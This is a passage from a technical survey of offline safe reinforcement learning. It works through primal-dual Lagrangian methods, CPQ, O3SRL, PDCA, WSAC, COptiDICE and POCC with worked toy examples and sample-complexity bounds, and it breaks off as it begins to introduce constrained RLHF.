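Averaging over rounds repairs this. Each update adds $\eta\,(J_C(\pi_t)-b)$ to the multiplier, or leaves it higher than that if it would have gone below zero. Starting from $\lambda_1=0$ and adding up $T$ rounds gives

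$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}J_C(\pi_t)-b\;\le\;\frac{\lambda_{T+1}}{\eta T}.$$

As long as $\lambda$ stays bounded, the average excess cost shrinks to zero. In the example, 100 rounds contain 53 of A and 47 of B, for an average cost of 0.53. After 1,000 rounds, the average falls to 0.503. A mixture that draws one past policy for each run has exactly this average cost.

*A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) mentions counterexamples where convergence fails without averaging. Averaging the visitation distributions would turn the mixture of policies into a single stationary policy, but an offline learner would have to estimate a distribution for every policy in the mixture. Offline methods therefore usually return the mixture itself.

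Mixtures are awkward to deploy, though. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, object that the learner must store every intermediate policy, and that the cost limit holds only on average over the random draw of a policy. If a company drew one policy for each car in its fleet from the three-action mixture, half the cars would permanently run at twice the cost limit.

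Their remedy is to add a bonus for randomness, the policy's entropy, with a small weight $\tau$. The maximiser at each price is then unique and changes smoothly. With $\tau=0.05$ in the three-action problem, the probability of A is almost exactly

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{(\lambda-0.2)/0.05}},$$

which falls from 98% at $\lambda=0$ to 50% at $\lambda=0.2$ and 2% at $\lambda=0.4$. The multiplier can now settle near 0.2, where the last policy is itself the half-and-half optimum. Lu and colleagues prove that a version with one policy update per round brings the last policy within $\epsilon$ of the optimum after roughly $\epsilon^{-3.5}$ policy-gradient evaluations. This counts computation rather than recorded data, so it does not settle how well the loop works when a fixed dataset supplies the cost estimates.

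The bonus usually reduces the reward somewhat. In an experiment in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), the standard method's last policy violated the constraint because of oscillation. A regularised method met the constraint but earned slightly less reward than an "optimistic" variant of the update, which hardly oscillated and was the best of the four methods compared.

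Practitioners more often adjust the controller that updates $\lambda$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the policy violates the limit if $\lambda$ reacts too slowly and becomes overcautious if $\lambda$ reacts too strongly. PID multipliers, which Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel introduced in 2020, respond to the current violation and its rate of change as well as to the accumulated total. This damps the swings when the policy changes gradually. It cannot help a learner that jumps to the best deterministic policy in every round, because no value of $\lambda$ makes it choose a mixture.

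Calvo-Fullana and colleagues instead keep updating the multiplier $\lambda$ during deployment, using the measured costs. They give the policy $\lambda$ as an extra input and train it over the whole range of values. If the policy is optimal for every $\lambda$, the long-run average cost meets the limit with probability one. This is attractive for an offline learner because the multiplier responds to real costs rather than estimates, but the correction comes only after the agent has incurred those costs.

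### Batch policy learning under constraints

The first algorithm to run the loop on a fixed dataset came from Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019), in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*. They treat it as a repeated game between a policy player and a multiplier player. One round goes as follows:

1. Learn a policy for the current $\lambda$ by fitted Q-iteration. This trains a sequence of regressions, the $k$-th of which predicts $R-\lambda C+\gamma\max_{a'}Q_{k-1}(s',a')$ from the recorded state and action. The policy takes the action with the highest final value.
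2. Estimate that policy's reward and cost separately by fitted Q evaluation. The regressions are the same except that the policy's own action at $s'$ replaces the maximum, so the target for cost is $C+\gamma Q_{k-1}(s',\pi(s'))$.
3. Average the policies into a mixture $\bar\pi$ and the multipliers into $\bar\lambda$.
4. Compute the gap between the best Lagrangian value that any policy achieves against $\bar\lambda$ and the worst value that any permitted multiplier inflicts on $\bar\pi$. Stop and return $\bar\pi$ if the gap is below a tolerance $\omega$.
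5. Otherwise update $\lambda$ with an online learning rule that keeps it below a fixed cap.

The number of rounds grows with the square of the cap divided by $\omega$, so a tight limit, which needs a high cap, takes many rounds.

Le and colleagues tested the method on an 8×8 grid with holes and on an image-based car-racing game. In the racing game, the dataset had about 94,000 transitions, and the learner had to limit both braking and distance from the centre of the lane to 75% of the level of a driver trained without constraints. The mixture violated the braking limit for several rounds and then met both limits, with a driving score comparable to the unconstrained driver's. They also trained a different algorithm once, with the multipliers fixed at the values their method had found, and the result did not meet the limits acceptably. Small changes in $\lambda$ had large effects, much as they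 did around 0.2 in the three-action problem.

They also suggest deploying only the best policy in the mixture, judged by its estimated reward and cost. In the three-action problem that would be B, so the extra 0.1 of reward would be lost.

The theory behind the method makes two strong assumptions, neither of which holds in continuous control. It assumes that the data cover the states that any sequence of policies could reach, even one that changes policy at every step, and that the regression models can represent every regression target exactly. In *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021) adapted the method to three simulated robots, and it diverged on all of them. They attribute this to large value errors on actions outside the data.

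### Adding a multiplier to standard offline algorithms

Offline algorithms without constraints deal with unfamiliar actions by keeping the policy near the data. BCQ trains a generative model of the recorded actions and allows only small changes to its samples. BEAR penalises the distance between the policy's actions and the recorded ones. Xu and colleagues added a Lagrange multiplier and a second value function for cost to each algorithm, producing BCQ-Lagrangian and BEAR-Lagrangian, now usually called BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag.

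They intended both as baselines, and they explain why the combination works poorly. If half the data came from an unsafe policy, staying close to the data conflicts with meeting the limit. BEAR-Lag has one multiplier for each requirement, and in their experiments the two rose alternately until reward hardly influenced the policy. BCQ-Lag did better but had zigzag learning curves. Removing the unsafe half of the data would end the conflict, but it would also remove high-reward transitions that a good policy could have combined with safe ones.

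The constraint, as Xu and colleagues write it for this approach, has a further problem. It averages the estimated future cost over the states in the dataset, whereas $J_C$ is the expected cost from the initial states. In the two-road problem, always taking the costly road has a true cost of 0.9. The average over the recorded states is only 0.18, because 81% of the records come from the free road, where future cost is zero. This policy would therefore satisfy a limit of 0.2, even with a perfect value function.

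Better control of the multiplier has not made the approach reliable. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag with PID multipliers. On the benchmark's Safety Gym tasks, BCQ-Lag's average cost was 2.88 times the limit and BEAR-Lag's was 2.06 times. On its driving tasks, BEAR-Lag's cost was well within the limit, but it earned almost no reward.

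### CPQ: making unfamiliar actions look costly

Xu and colleagues proposed Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ) as the alternative. It treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe and needs no separate rule to keep the policy near the data.

CPQ first trains a model of the recorded actions, a variational autoencoder, and uses it to flag actions sampled from the policy that look unlike the data. It then fits the cost function $Q_C$ by minimising

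$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[(Q_C-\mathcal T^\pi Q_C)^2\big]-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{data},\,a\sim\nu}\big[Q_C(s,a)\big],$$

where $\mathcal T^\pi Q_C$ is the immediate cost plus the discounted estimate at the next state, and $\nu$ produces the flagged actions. The first term fits the records. The second pushes up the cost of flagged actions, and $\alpha$ adjusts itself until their cost reaches about 1.5 times the limit.

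The reward function ignores continuations that fail the cost test. With $l$ as the limit on the discounted sum, its target is

$$R+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a'\sim\pi}\big[\mathbf 1\{Q_C(s',a')\le l\}\,Q_R(s',a')\big],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf 1$ equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Finally, the policy maximises $\mathbf 1\{Q_C\le l\}\,Q_R$. No multiplier on cost appears in the policy update. Xu and colleagues tried one and found that it worked badly, because the inflated costs of unfamiliar actions spill over to familiar actions nearby.

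Replacing a failing value with zero is pessimistic only if rewards are never negative, as they assume; with negative rewards it would make unsafe actions attractive. The test also evaluates each action as if the current policy were followed afterwards. In the three-action problem with $\gamma=0.9$ and $l=5$, if the learner always picks B, then A passes, since one A followed by B for ever costs 1. If the learner then switches to always picking A, the cost estimates become 10 for A and 9 for B. Both actions fail and every value is zero, so the values give no reason to return to B. With gradual updates, A starts to fail once its probability exceeds 4/9, and the policy can hover close to the optimum.

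On three simulated robots, with half the data from a safe policy and half from an unsafe one, CPQ earned more reward than BCQ-Lag and BEAR-Lag while staying within the limit. It did not do as well on the wider range of tasks in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Its cost was 9.7 and 12.5 times the limit on two tasks in which a car has to reach the right button, and on the driving tasks it had almost no cost and no reward. The paper attributes these failures to errors in the cost estimate, since a slightly low estimate removes the penalty altogether and a slightly high one rules out useful behaviour. CPQ is especially sensitive to these errors because it uses a hard threshold. It also inflates the estimated cost of unfamiliar actions only, so it doesn't help when familiar actions lead to states that are rare in the data.

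### O3SRL: an offline learner and a bandit

Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025), in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, solve the game of Le and colleagues with less computation. By their count, each round of the older method takes two calls to an offline learner and four policy evaluations, while their framework, O3SRL, needs one call to an offline learner. Each round of O3SRL relabels every record with the reward $R-\lambda(C-b)$, passes the dataset to the learner, and updates $\lambda$ with a no-regret rule, meaning one whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. O3SRL outputs the average of the policies and the average of the multipliers.

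The guarantee is short. If the offline learner is within $\epsilon_{\text{RL}}$ of optimal on each relabelled problem and the multiplier's total regret after $T$ rounds is $\mathcal R_T$, neither player can improve on the averaged solution by more than

$$\epsilon_{\text{RL}}+\frac{\mathcal R_T}{T}.$$

To avoid a separate cost estimate, the practical algorithm restricts $\lambda$ to $K$ values and chooses among them with EXP3, a bandit algorithm that needs feedback only on the value it has just used. EXP3 shifts probability towards multipliers with a low Lagrangian value, so it favours large multipliers when the policy is over the cost limit and small ones when it is under. Choosing $\lambda$ this way adds errors of order $\sqrt{K/T}$ and $1/K$.

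The tested version departs from the theory in two ways. It takes only ten gradient steps between updates to the bandit, and it returns the last policy instead of the average, which would take too much memory. The theorem covers neither change. Even so, with a cost limit of 5 per episode, O3SRL was the only one of nine methods whose average cost met the limit on all eight robot tasks. Individual runs were less reliable. On DroneRun, its cost averaged 0.68 of the limit over three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.18. Since costs cannot be negative, two runs must have had almost no cost and one about twice the limit.

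A comparison with fixed multipliers on DroneCircle, with a limit of 40, shows why adjusting $\lambda$ is worthwhile:

| Multiplier | Reward | Cost as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0.90 | 2.27 |
| Fixed, second value | 0.87 | 2.21 |
| Fixed, third value | 0.82 | 1.88 |
| Fixed, fourth value | 0.52 | 0.08 |
| Fixed at 5 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| O3SRL | 0.65 | 0.85 |

With fixed multipliers, the policies' costs jump from well over the limit to almost zero, like A and B in the three-action problem, while O3SRL's cost falls in between. A finer grid of multipliers might have filled some of the gap. O3SRL never finishes optimising for any one multiplier, which is probably why its last policy can fall between the extremes when a fully optimised policy would not.

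The cap on the multiplier $\lambda$ also matters. With a cost limit of 5, lowering the cap from 5 to 2 raised the cost to 8 times the limit on CarCircle and 13 times on DroneCircle. The guarantee applies to an equilibrium in which $\lambda$ cannot exceed the cap, and if meeting the limit requires a larger $\lambda$, that equilibrium violates the limit.

### The cost of policies that the data do not cover

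Every method that adjusts $\lambda$ has to determine whether the current policy exceeds the cost limit. While $\lambda$ is low, that policy is close to the unconstrained optimum, and if the data do not cover it, its estimated cost is largely extrapolated.

Such errors carry through to the final policy. Suppose the learner in the three-action problem estimates from the data that A costs 0.8 instead of 1. The loop settles on a mixture that picks A 62.5% of the time, which has an estimated cost of 0.5 and a true cost of 0.625. If the estimate is 0.45, A alone appears to meet the limit, so $\lambda$ falls to zero and the learner always picks A, at twice the permitted cost.

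O3SRL drops the separate evaluation but still has this problem, because its bandit needs an estimate of the current policy's Lagrangian value, which the theory assumes to be unbiased. The offline learner must also be accurate at every value of $\lambda$, including $\lambda=0$, where the best policy ignores cost. Chemingui and colleagues argue that common coverage measures do not depend on the reward. This holds for measures over all policies, but a measure for the optimal policy alone changes with $\lambda$, because the optimal policy does.

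PDCA, the primal-dual-critic algorithm of Hong and colleagues, still has the requirement but reduces the others. In each round it updates the policy first, then sets the multiplier to zero if the estimated cost is within the limit and to its cap if not. The policy must therefore change gradually, for instance by multiplying each action's probability by an exponential of its estimated value. In the three-action problem the cap is 3. A has an advantage of 0.2 over B when the multiplier is 0 and a disadvantage of 2.8 when it is 3, so the two balance if the multiplier is 3 in one round out of 15. The average multiplier is then 0.2, the correct value, and with small steps the policy stays near an even split between A and B.

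To update the policy, PDCA selects two value functions from those that roughly fit the recorded transitions: one for reward that makes the policy look poor relative to the data, and one for cost that makes its cost look high. Updating the multiplier requires the correct sign of $J_C(\pi)-b$, which a deliberately pessimistic estimate cannot be relied on to give, so PDCA makes a third, separate estimate of cost. This third estimate is why the data must cover every candidate policy.

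In return, PDCA needs its value functions to represent only the true values of the candidate policies, a weaker condition than that of Le and colleagues. The number of records it requires grows as

$$\frac{C_2^2}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\xi^2\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $C_2$ is the largest root-mean-square density ratio of any candidate policy, $\xi$ is the slack and $\epsilon$ is the error in the discounted sums. Halving the slack quadruples the data. The corresponding bound for Le and colleagues' method grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-10}$. In practice the difference has been smaller. PDCA outperformed the older method on random problems with ten states, but on five robot tasks its average cost met the limit only once and was between 2.3 and 3.5 times the limit on the other four.

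Wei, Ghosh and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarially Trained Weighted Actor-Critic for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, conjecture that primal-dual methods need coverage of all policies, by analogy with a known result for offline two-player games. If they are right, this requirement is specific to methods that evaluate one policy after another, since Ko and colleagues use a multiplier in a visitation-based problem and need coverage of only one optimal policy.

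Their own algorithm, WSAC, drops the search for $\lambda$. It fixes a large multiplier and penalises cost only above that of a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which can be the data policy. With nothing to adjust, WSAC needs the data to cover only the reference. Given enough data and training, its reward is at least the reference's, up to small errors, and its cost satisfies

$$J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi_{\text{ref}})+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\lambda}+\text{small errors}.$$

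At $\gamma=0.99$, keeping the middle term below 0.01 requires a multiplier of 10,000. The bound is also relative to the reference. It is useless if the reference is unsafe, and it leaves budget unused if the reference is very safe. If the reference in the three-action problem is B, a large multiplier keeps the learner at B.

The pseudocode penalises each action separately, which causes another problem when the reference policy is randomised. If the reference picks A and B equally often, A's cost is 0.5 above the reference's average. Any multiplier above 0.4 then makes B the better choice, and reward falls to 0.8, below the reference's 0.9. The reward guarantee therefore seems to need either a deterministic reference or a penalty computed after averaging over actions, as in Wei and colleagues' written objective.

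WSAC uses only two value functions and a policy, with no inner loop for the multiplier and no separate cost evaluation. It stayed within the cost limit on each of four robot tasks, with an average cost of 0.51 times the limit. Its average reward was 0.41, almost the same as the 0.42 from imitating the whole dataset, which had a cost of 1.20 times the limit.

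## Optimising the visitation distribution

The algorithms in the previous section search for the right multiplier on the cost by repeatedly producing a policy and estimating its cost. COptiDICE, the method of Lee and colleagues, produces a policy only after the search ends. It solves the linear programme for the density ratio $w=d/d^D$, with a multiplier for each constraint. It is a DICE (distribution correction estimation) method, one of a family that estimates density ratios from data. The full algorithm limits an upper bound on the cost, whereas the basic version derived below limits the estimate itself.

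### From the linear programme to averages over the data

The derivation starts from the linear programme and adds a penalty for moving away from the data:

$$\max_{d\ge 0}\;J_R(d)-\alpha\,D_f(d\,\|\,d^D)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad J_C(d)\le b\quad\text{and the flow constraint for every }s.$$

Here $J_R(d)$ and $J_C(d)$ are the expected reward and cost under $d$. The penalty $D_f(d\,\|\,d^D)=\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[f(w)]$ is an f-divergence, which measures how much the two distributions differ. $D_f$ uses a strictly convex $f$ with $f(1)=0$, so the penalty vanishes when $d=d^D$. Choosing $f(x)=x\log x$ gives the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The weight $\alpha>0$ sets the penalty's strength, and $\alpha=0$ would restore the original programme. Lee and colleagues assume that $d^D$ is positive everywhere. In practice, the solution can use only the state-action pairs in the data.

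Each constraint now gets a multiplier: $\lambda\ge 0$ for the cost limit, and a number $\nu(s)$ of either sign for the flow equation of each state. The Lagrangian is the objective above plus

$$-\lambda\Big(\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)C(s,a)-b\Big)-\sum_{s}\nu(s)\Big[\sum_a d(s,a)-(1-\gamma)p_0(s)-\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,d(s',a')\Big].$$

The last sum is awkward offline because it needs the probability of arriving in $s$ from every other state. Changing the order of summation removes the difficulty. Instead of adding up the arrivals in each state, one follows each pair $(s,a)$ forward to its next state $s'$ and counts $\gamma\nu(s')$ there. The terms that multiply $d(s,a)$ then add up to

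$$e_{\lambda,\nu}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda C(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[\nu(s')]-\nu(s).$$

If $\nu(s)$ is the value of being in state $s$, this is the advantage of action $a$, the amount by which taking it beats that value under the penalised reward $R-\lambda C$. Substituting $d=w\,d^D$ turns the whole Lagrangian, with the arguments $(s,a)$ left out, into

$$\lambda b+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s_0)]+\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w\,e_{\lambda,\nu}-\alpha f(w)\big].$$

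Every term is now an average over recorded transitions or start states, apart from the constant $\lambda b$.

The problem is to maximise over $w$ and minimise over the multipliers. Because it is convex, the order does not matter if Slater's condition holds, as Kim and colleagues set out for the version without a cost limit. Maximising over $w$ first is easy, since each pair has its own term. Setting the derivative $e-\alpha f'(w)$ to zero, and ruling out negative ratios, gives

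$$w_{\lambda,\nu}(s,a)=\max\Big\{0,\;(f')^{-1}\Big(\frac{e_{\lambda,\nu}(s,a)}{\alpha}\Big)\Big\}.$$

For the KL divergence this is $\exp(e/\alpha-1)$, which is always positive. For $f(x)=\tfrac12(x-1)^2$ it is $\max\{0,\,1+e/\alpha\}$, so any pair with an advantage of $-\alpha$ or less gets zero weight.

Putting the formula for $w$ back into the Lagrangian leaves a function of the multipliers alone. With the KL divergence, the problem becomes

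$$\min_{\lambda\ge 0,\;\nu}\;L(\lambda,\nu)=\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\Big[\exp\Big(\frac{e_{\lambda,\nu}(s,a)}{\alpha}-1\Big)\Big]+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\nu(s_0)]+\lambda b.$$

This function is convex for any $f$ because it is the maximum over $w$ of functions linear in $\lambda$ and $\nu$.

### One minimisation instead of three learners

An actor-critic method with a cost limit simultaneously trains a critic to estimate the value of the current policy, an actor to raise that value, and a multiplier that adjusts to the estimated cost. Each has its own objective, and every update to one changes the others' objectives.

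In COptiDICE, $\nu$ and $\lambda$ minimise the same function, and $w$ is given by a formula. If the states are stored in a table and the averages are exact, ordinary gradient descent with small steps therefore reaches the minimum without the oscillation of the primal-dual loop. The method also avoids a critic's errors on actions missing from the data, because $\nu$ depends only on the state.

The slopes of $L$ show what the minimisation does. The slope in $\lambda$ is

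$$b-\mathbb{E}_{d^D}\big[w_{\lambda,\nu}(s,a)\,C(s,a)\big],$$

the limit minus the reweighted cost of the records. Descent therefore updates $\lambda$ as the primal-dual loop does, but the cost estimate comes directly from $w$ and needs no separate evaluation of a policy. The slope in $\nu(s)$ is the inflow to state $s$ minus its total visitation. At the minimum these slopes are zero, so $w\,d^D$ satisfies the flow constraint. Before then, $w\,d^D$ need not be the visitation distribution of any policy, and the cost estimate that drives $\lambda$ may belong to no policy either.

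*OptiDICE* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2021) had already used this approach to solve the problem without a cost limit. With $\lambda$ fixed, COptiDICE reduces to OptiDICE with the reward $R-\lambda C$, so the cost limit adds only one unknown, $\lambda$.

The penalty also breaks the tie between mixtures of A and B that caused problems for the primal-dual methods in the three-action problem. Since $f$ is strictly convex, each pair $(\lambda,\nu)$ has exactly one best $w$, so the correct multipliers determine the solution. The entropy bonus of Lu and colleagues had the same effect, but it pulls the policy towards equal probabilities for all actions, whereas this penalty pulls the solution towards the data distribution.

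### What the penalty weight trades

Suppose that the data for the three-action problem contain A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each. There is only one state, so $\nu$ serves only to make the probabilities sum to one, and the solution with a KL penalty is

$$d(a)\propto d^D(a)\,\exp\Big(\frac{R(a)-\lambda C(a)}{\alpha}\Big).$$

If the limit binds, action A has probability 0.5, so its weight, $0.4\,e^{(1-\lambda)/\alpha}$, equals the combined weight of B and C, $0.3\,(e^{0.8/\alpha}+1)$. Solving this equation gives $\lambda$.

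| $\alpha$ | $\lambda$ | A | B | C | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.229 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0002 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.117 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.66 | 0.41 |

At $\alpha=0.1$ the solution is almost the true optimum. The multiplier is slightly above 0.2 because it also offsets the greater share of A in the data. At $\alpha=1$ the limit still binds, but the penalty keeps the worthless action C in use. The resulting policy is worse than always choosing B, which gives a reward of 0.8 at no cost. When $\alpha$ exceeds about 1.33, the limit no longer binds, and the policy approaches the action frequencies in the data, which give a reward of 0.64 at a cost of 0.4.

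A larger $\alpha$ makes the estimates more reliable by keeping the density ratios closer to 1, so that each estimate depends on more of the records. Roughly, $n$ records weighted by $w$ are as informative as $n/\mathbb{E}_{d^D}[w^2]$ unweighted ones. In the two-road problem, always taking the costly road reduces the useful data to a tenth.

The penalty applies to states as well as actions. The KL divergence for always taking the costly road is $\log 10$, or about 2.3. Of that, 0.23 comes from the decision at the start and the other 2.07 comes from time spent on the road. A penalty on action probabilities alone, weighted by how often the new policy visits each state, would count only the 0.23.

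A large $\alpha$ does not make a policy safe, however, because the data may be unsafe. If the data contained A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each, the penalty would pull the policy towards data that exceeds the cost limit. To bring the cost down to 0.5, the multiplier $\lambda$ would have to rise to about 1.9 at $\alpha=1$ and about 14.5 at $\alpha=10$. A cap on $\lambda$ could rule out such values.

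### Where the derivation stops being exact

Random transitions cause the first error. The advantage contains the average of $\nu$ over all possible next states, but each record has only one next state. COptiDICE computes $w$ from that one sample, and the average of a non-linear function differs from the function of the average. Lee and colleagues note that the resulting loss is an upper bound on $L$ and equals $L$ when transitions are deterministic, as in many simulated robot tasks.

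The error matters for safety because it underweights bad outcomes. Giving each record its own weight solves a different problem, in which the agent can reweight the outcomes of its actions as well as the actions, with $\alpha$ setting the penalty for doing so. Suppose that an action leads to a hazardous state 10% of the time, and that $\gamma\nu$ is 0.3 lower there than in the alternative. With a KL penalty, the records of bad outcomes have their weight multiplied by $e^{-0.3/\alpha}$. At $\alpha=1$, they make up 7.6% of the weighted records for that action. At $\alpha=0.1$, they make up only 0.6%, so the hazard nearly disappears from the estimated cost. A small $\alpha$ is therefore much riskier in a random environment than the three-action problem suggests.

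Large state spaces bring a second difficulty because a neural network has to represent $\nu$. Training is then no longer a convex problem. The restricted set of functions also weakens the flow constraint, because minimising over $\nu$ enforces flow only in the directions in which $\nu$ can vary. In the extreme case, the set contains only the optimal value function. Nothing then enforces flow, and without the penalty any $w$ that uses only optimal actions maximises the Lagrangian, however it distributes them over states. Ko and colleagues prove that such false solutions, which they call spurious saddle points, can persist in the constrained problem even when the available functions include an optimal policy's visitation distribution and the optimal action values for every combination of reward and constraint signals.

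The third gap is that samples from $d^D$ are enough for the minimisation but not for recovering a policy by division, which requires the probabilities themselves, or at least those of the data policy. In continuous problems, Lee and colleagues avoid the division by imitating recorded actions weighted by $w$, which introduces other errors.

### Guarantees from data that cover one good policy

COptiDICE has no proven bound on how much data it needs. Theoretical work on the linear programme provides such bounds, and they require the data to cover only one optimal policy.

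A penalty is one way to get a guarantee, but the guaranteed error shrinks slowly. *Revisiting the Linear-Programming Framework for Offline RL with General Function Approximation* (Ozdaglar, Pattathil and colleagues, 2022) reports that the earlier analysis of a penalised programme guarantees an error that shrinks as $n^{-1/6}$ with $n$ records. The exponent comes from balancing two effects of $\alpha$. The penalty reduces reward in proportion to $\alpha$, but a weaker penalty leaves the objective flatter, so sampling errors of order $n^{-1/2}$ in the objective can move the solution by about $\sqrt{n^{-1/2}/\alpha}$. The two effects balance at $\alpha\approx n^{-1/6}$. Halving the guaranteed error then takes 64 times as much data, compared with four times at the usual rate of $n^{-1/2}$.

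Ozdaglar and colleagues reach $n^{-1/2}$ by dropping the penalty and limiting the flow violation directly. They study reward without a cost limit, but the main step applies to both. For any non-negative table $d$, let $\Delta_d(s)$ be the amount by which it violates the flow equation of state $s$, and let $\pi_d$ be the policy that division recovers from it. If costs lie between 0 and 1, then

$$\Big|\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)C(s,a)-J_C(\pi_d)\Big|\;\le\;\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_s|\Delta_d(s)|.$$

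The proof compares $d$ with the true visitation distribution of $\pi_d$. Both have the same action probabilities in each state, so they differ only in state frequencies. Let $x(s)$ be that difference. Subtracting one flow equation from the other shows that $x$ equals $\Delta_d$ plus $\gamma$ times $x$ moved forward by one step. Moving mass between states cannot increase its total size, so $\|x\|\le\|\Delta_d\|+\gamma\|x\|$, where $\|\cdot\|$ is the sum of absolute values. Rearranging gives the bound.

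The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ makes this condition demanding. The earlier limit of 20 per 1,000-step episode became $b=0.02$ at $\gamma=0.99$. To guarantee that the cost estimate is off by at most a tenth of that limit, the flow violations must sum to at most 0.00002.

The algorithm maximises estimated reward over a set of candidate density ratios, subject to a limit on the total estimated flow violation. This limit shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, just slowly enough that the true optimum satisfies it with high probability. In a large problem, most states appear too rarely in the data to estimate each state's violation separately. The algorithm therefore uses functions that assign each state a weight between −1 and 1. Each function gives a weighted sum of the violations, computed as an average over the data, and the total violation is the largest of these sums.

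The guarantee assumes that the candidates include the optimal density ratio, and that the sign functions include the correct pattern of signs for every candidate. It also assumes a known data policy, although an extension covers the case where it is unknown. With probability at least $1-6\delta$, the policy's reward falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{2\sqrt2\;\bar w\,\sqrt{\log(M/\delta)}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt n},$$

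where $\bar w$ is the largest value that a candidate ratio can take and $M$ is the number of candidate ratios times the number of sign functions.

A second result replaces the assumption about signs with a weaker one, that the candidate value functions include the optimal one. The error still shrinks as $n^{-1/2}$, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest gap in value between an optimal and a suboptimal action. The proof relies on the fact that, in an unconstrained problem, any policy that uses only optimal actions is optimal. This is not true under a cost limit. In the three-action problem, for example, A and B are both optimal at $\lambda=0.2$, but only one mixture of them solves the constrained problem. Extending the second result to CMDPs would therefore need a different argument.

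In 2024, Zhang, Peng and colleagues, in *Safe and Efficient*, extended the first result to cost limits. Their primal-dual algorithm, POCC, covers convex CMDPs, in which the objective and the constraint can be any convex functions of $d$. An example is to imitate an expert's visitation distribution while staying out of certain states. The algorithm uses the same limit on total flow violation and adds a cost limit with a small allowance $\kappa$:

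$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}\big[w(s,a)C(s,a)\big]\le b+\kappa.$$

POCC takes gradient steps on $w$, with one multiplier for the total flow violation and another for cost. After $K$ steps, it averages the density ratios and extracts one policy from the average, so it does not need to store a mixture of past policies.

The assumptions combine those of Ozdaglar and colleagues' first result with Slater's condition and bounds on the slopes of the objective, the constraint and the Lagrangian. The shortfall in reward and the excess over the cost limit then both have bounds of order

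$$\frac{\bar w\,\sqrt{\log(M/\delta)}}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt n}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt K}.$$

When the algorithm runs for at least as many steps as there are records in the dataset, the first term determines the rate. Zhang and colleagues present this rate as improving on that of PDCA, the primal-dual-critic algorithm, by a factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. However, PDCA's bound is for discounted sums and theirs is for normalised ones. On a common scale, both bounds depend on $\gamma$ in the same way, and the actual improvement is the weaker coverage requirement.

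The allowance $\kappa$ loosens the cost limit so that sampling error does not rule out the true optimum, but this means the theorem permits a violation. A designer could subtract the bound from $b$ in advance if the bound were small enough. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\bar w=10$, a logarithm of 10 and costs between 0 and 1, getting the first term below 0.01, half the limit in the example above, would take about 7 trillion records. The theorem is useful for its assumptions and its rate, but it does not certify that a policy is safe.

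No algorithm can improve much on the rate. Chen, Zhang and Wen (2022), in *A Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Method for Off-Policy Learning in CMDP*, prove that reaching an error of $\epsilon$ can require a number of records of order

$$\frac{\min\{|S||A|,\;|S|+I\}\;C^{\pi^*}}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ count the states and actions, $I$ is the number of cost limits and $C^{\pi^*}$ is the coverage of an optimal policy. Extra limits add little in this bound, since each counts as one more state at most. The same count appears in the geometry: a corner of the feasible set has at most $|S|+I$ positive entries, which is two in the three-action problem. Their own algorithm, DPDL, nearly matches the bound, though only for problems small enough for a table. Hong and Tewari (2024), in *A Primal-Dual Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Linear MDPs*, achieve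 the $\epsilon^{-2}$ rate efficiently with partial coverage when known features describe the rewards and transitions linearly.

Zhang and colleagues compared POCC with COptiDICE on FrozenLake, an 8×8 grid with holes, and set the cost limit to zero. They collected 200 trajectories from mixtures of an optimal and a random policy. POCC found the optimal path even when all the data came from the random policy. COptiDICE did well when the optimal policy made up 75% of the mixture, but at 50% it found a safe path in only about half its runs.

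The comparison probably overstates the difference between the two formulations. COptiDICE ran with a penalty weight of $\alpha=0.5$, while a single reward of 1 at the goal contributes at most 0.01 on the normalised scale at $\gamma=0.99$. A penalty this strong would make COptiDICE mostly imitate the data, which fails when the data is random. The theorem also does not cover POCC's result, because the tested version returns the last density ratio instead of the average, and a cost limit of zero rules out the strictly feasible policy that Slater's condition requires.

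POCC's average cost was within the limit on all five robot tasks, while COptiDICE's was within it on three. On the other two, BallRun and BallCircle, POCC's reward was about half of COptiDICE's or less, partly because POCC stayed within the limit.

### When the policy cannot change the states

The problem is much simpler when each episode has one decision. Latham and Moharrami (2026) study such a case in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of which of two responses is better. The prompt $x$ is the state, the response $a$ is the action, and the episode ends after one response.

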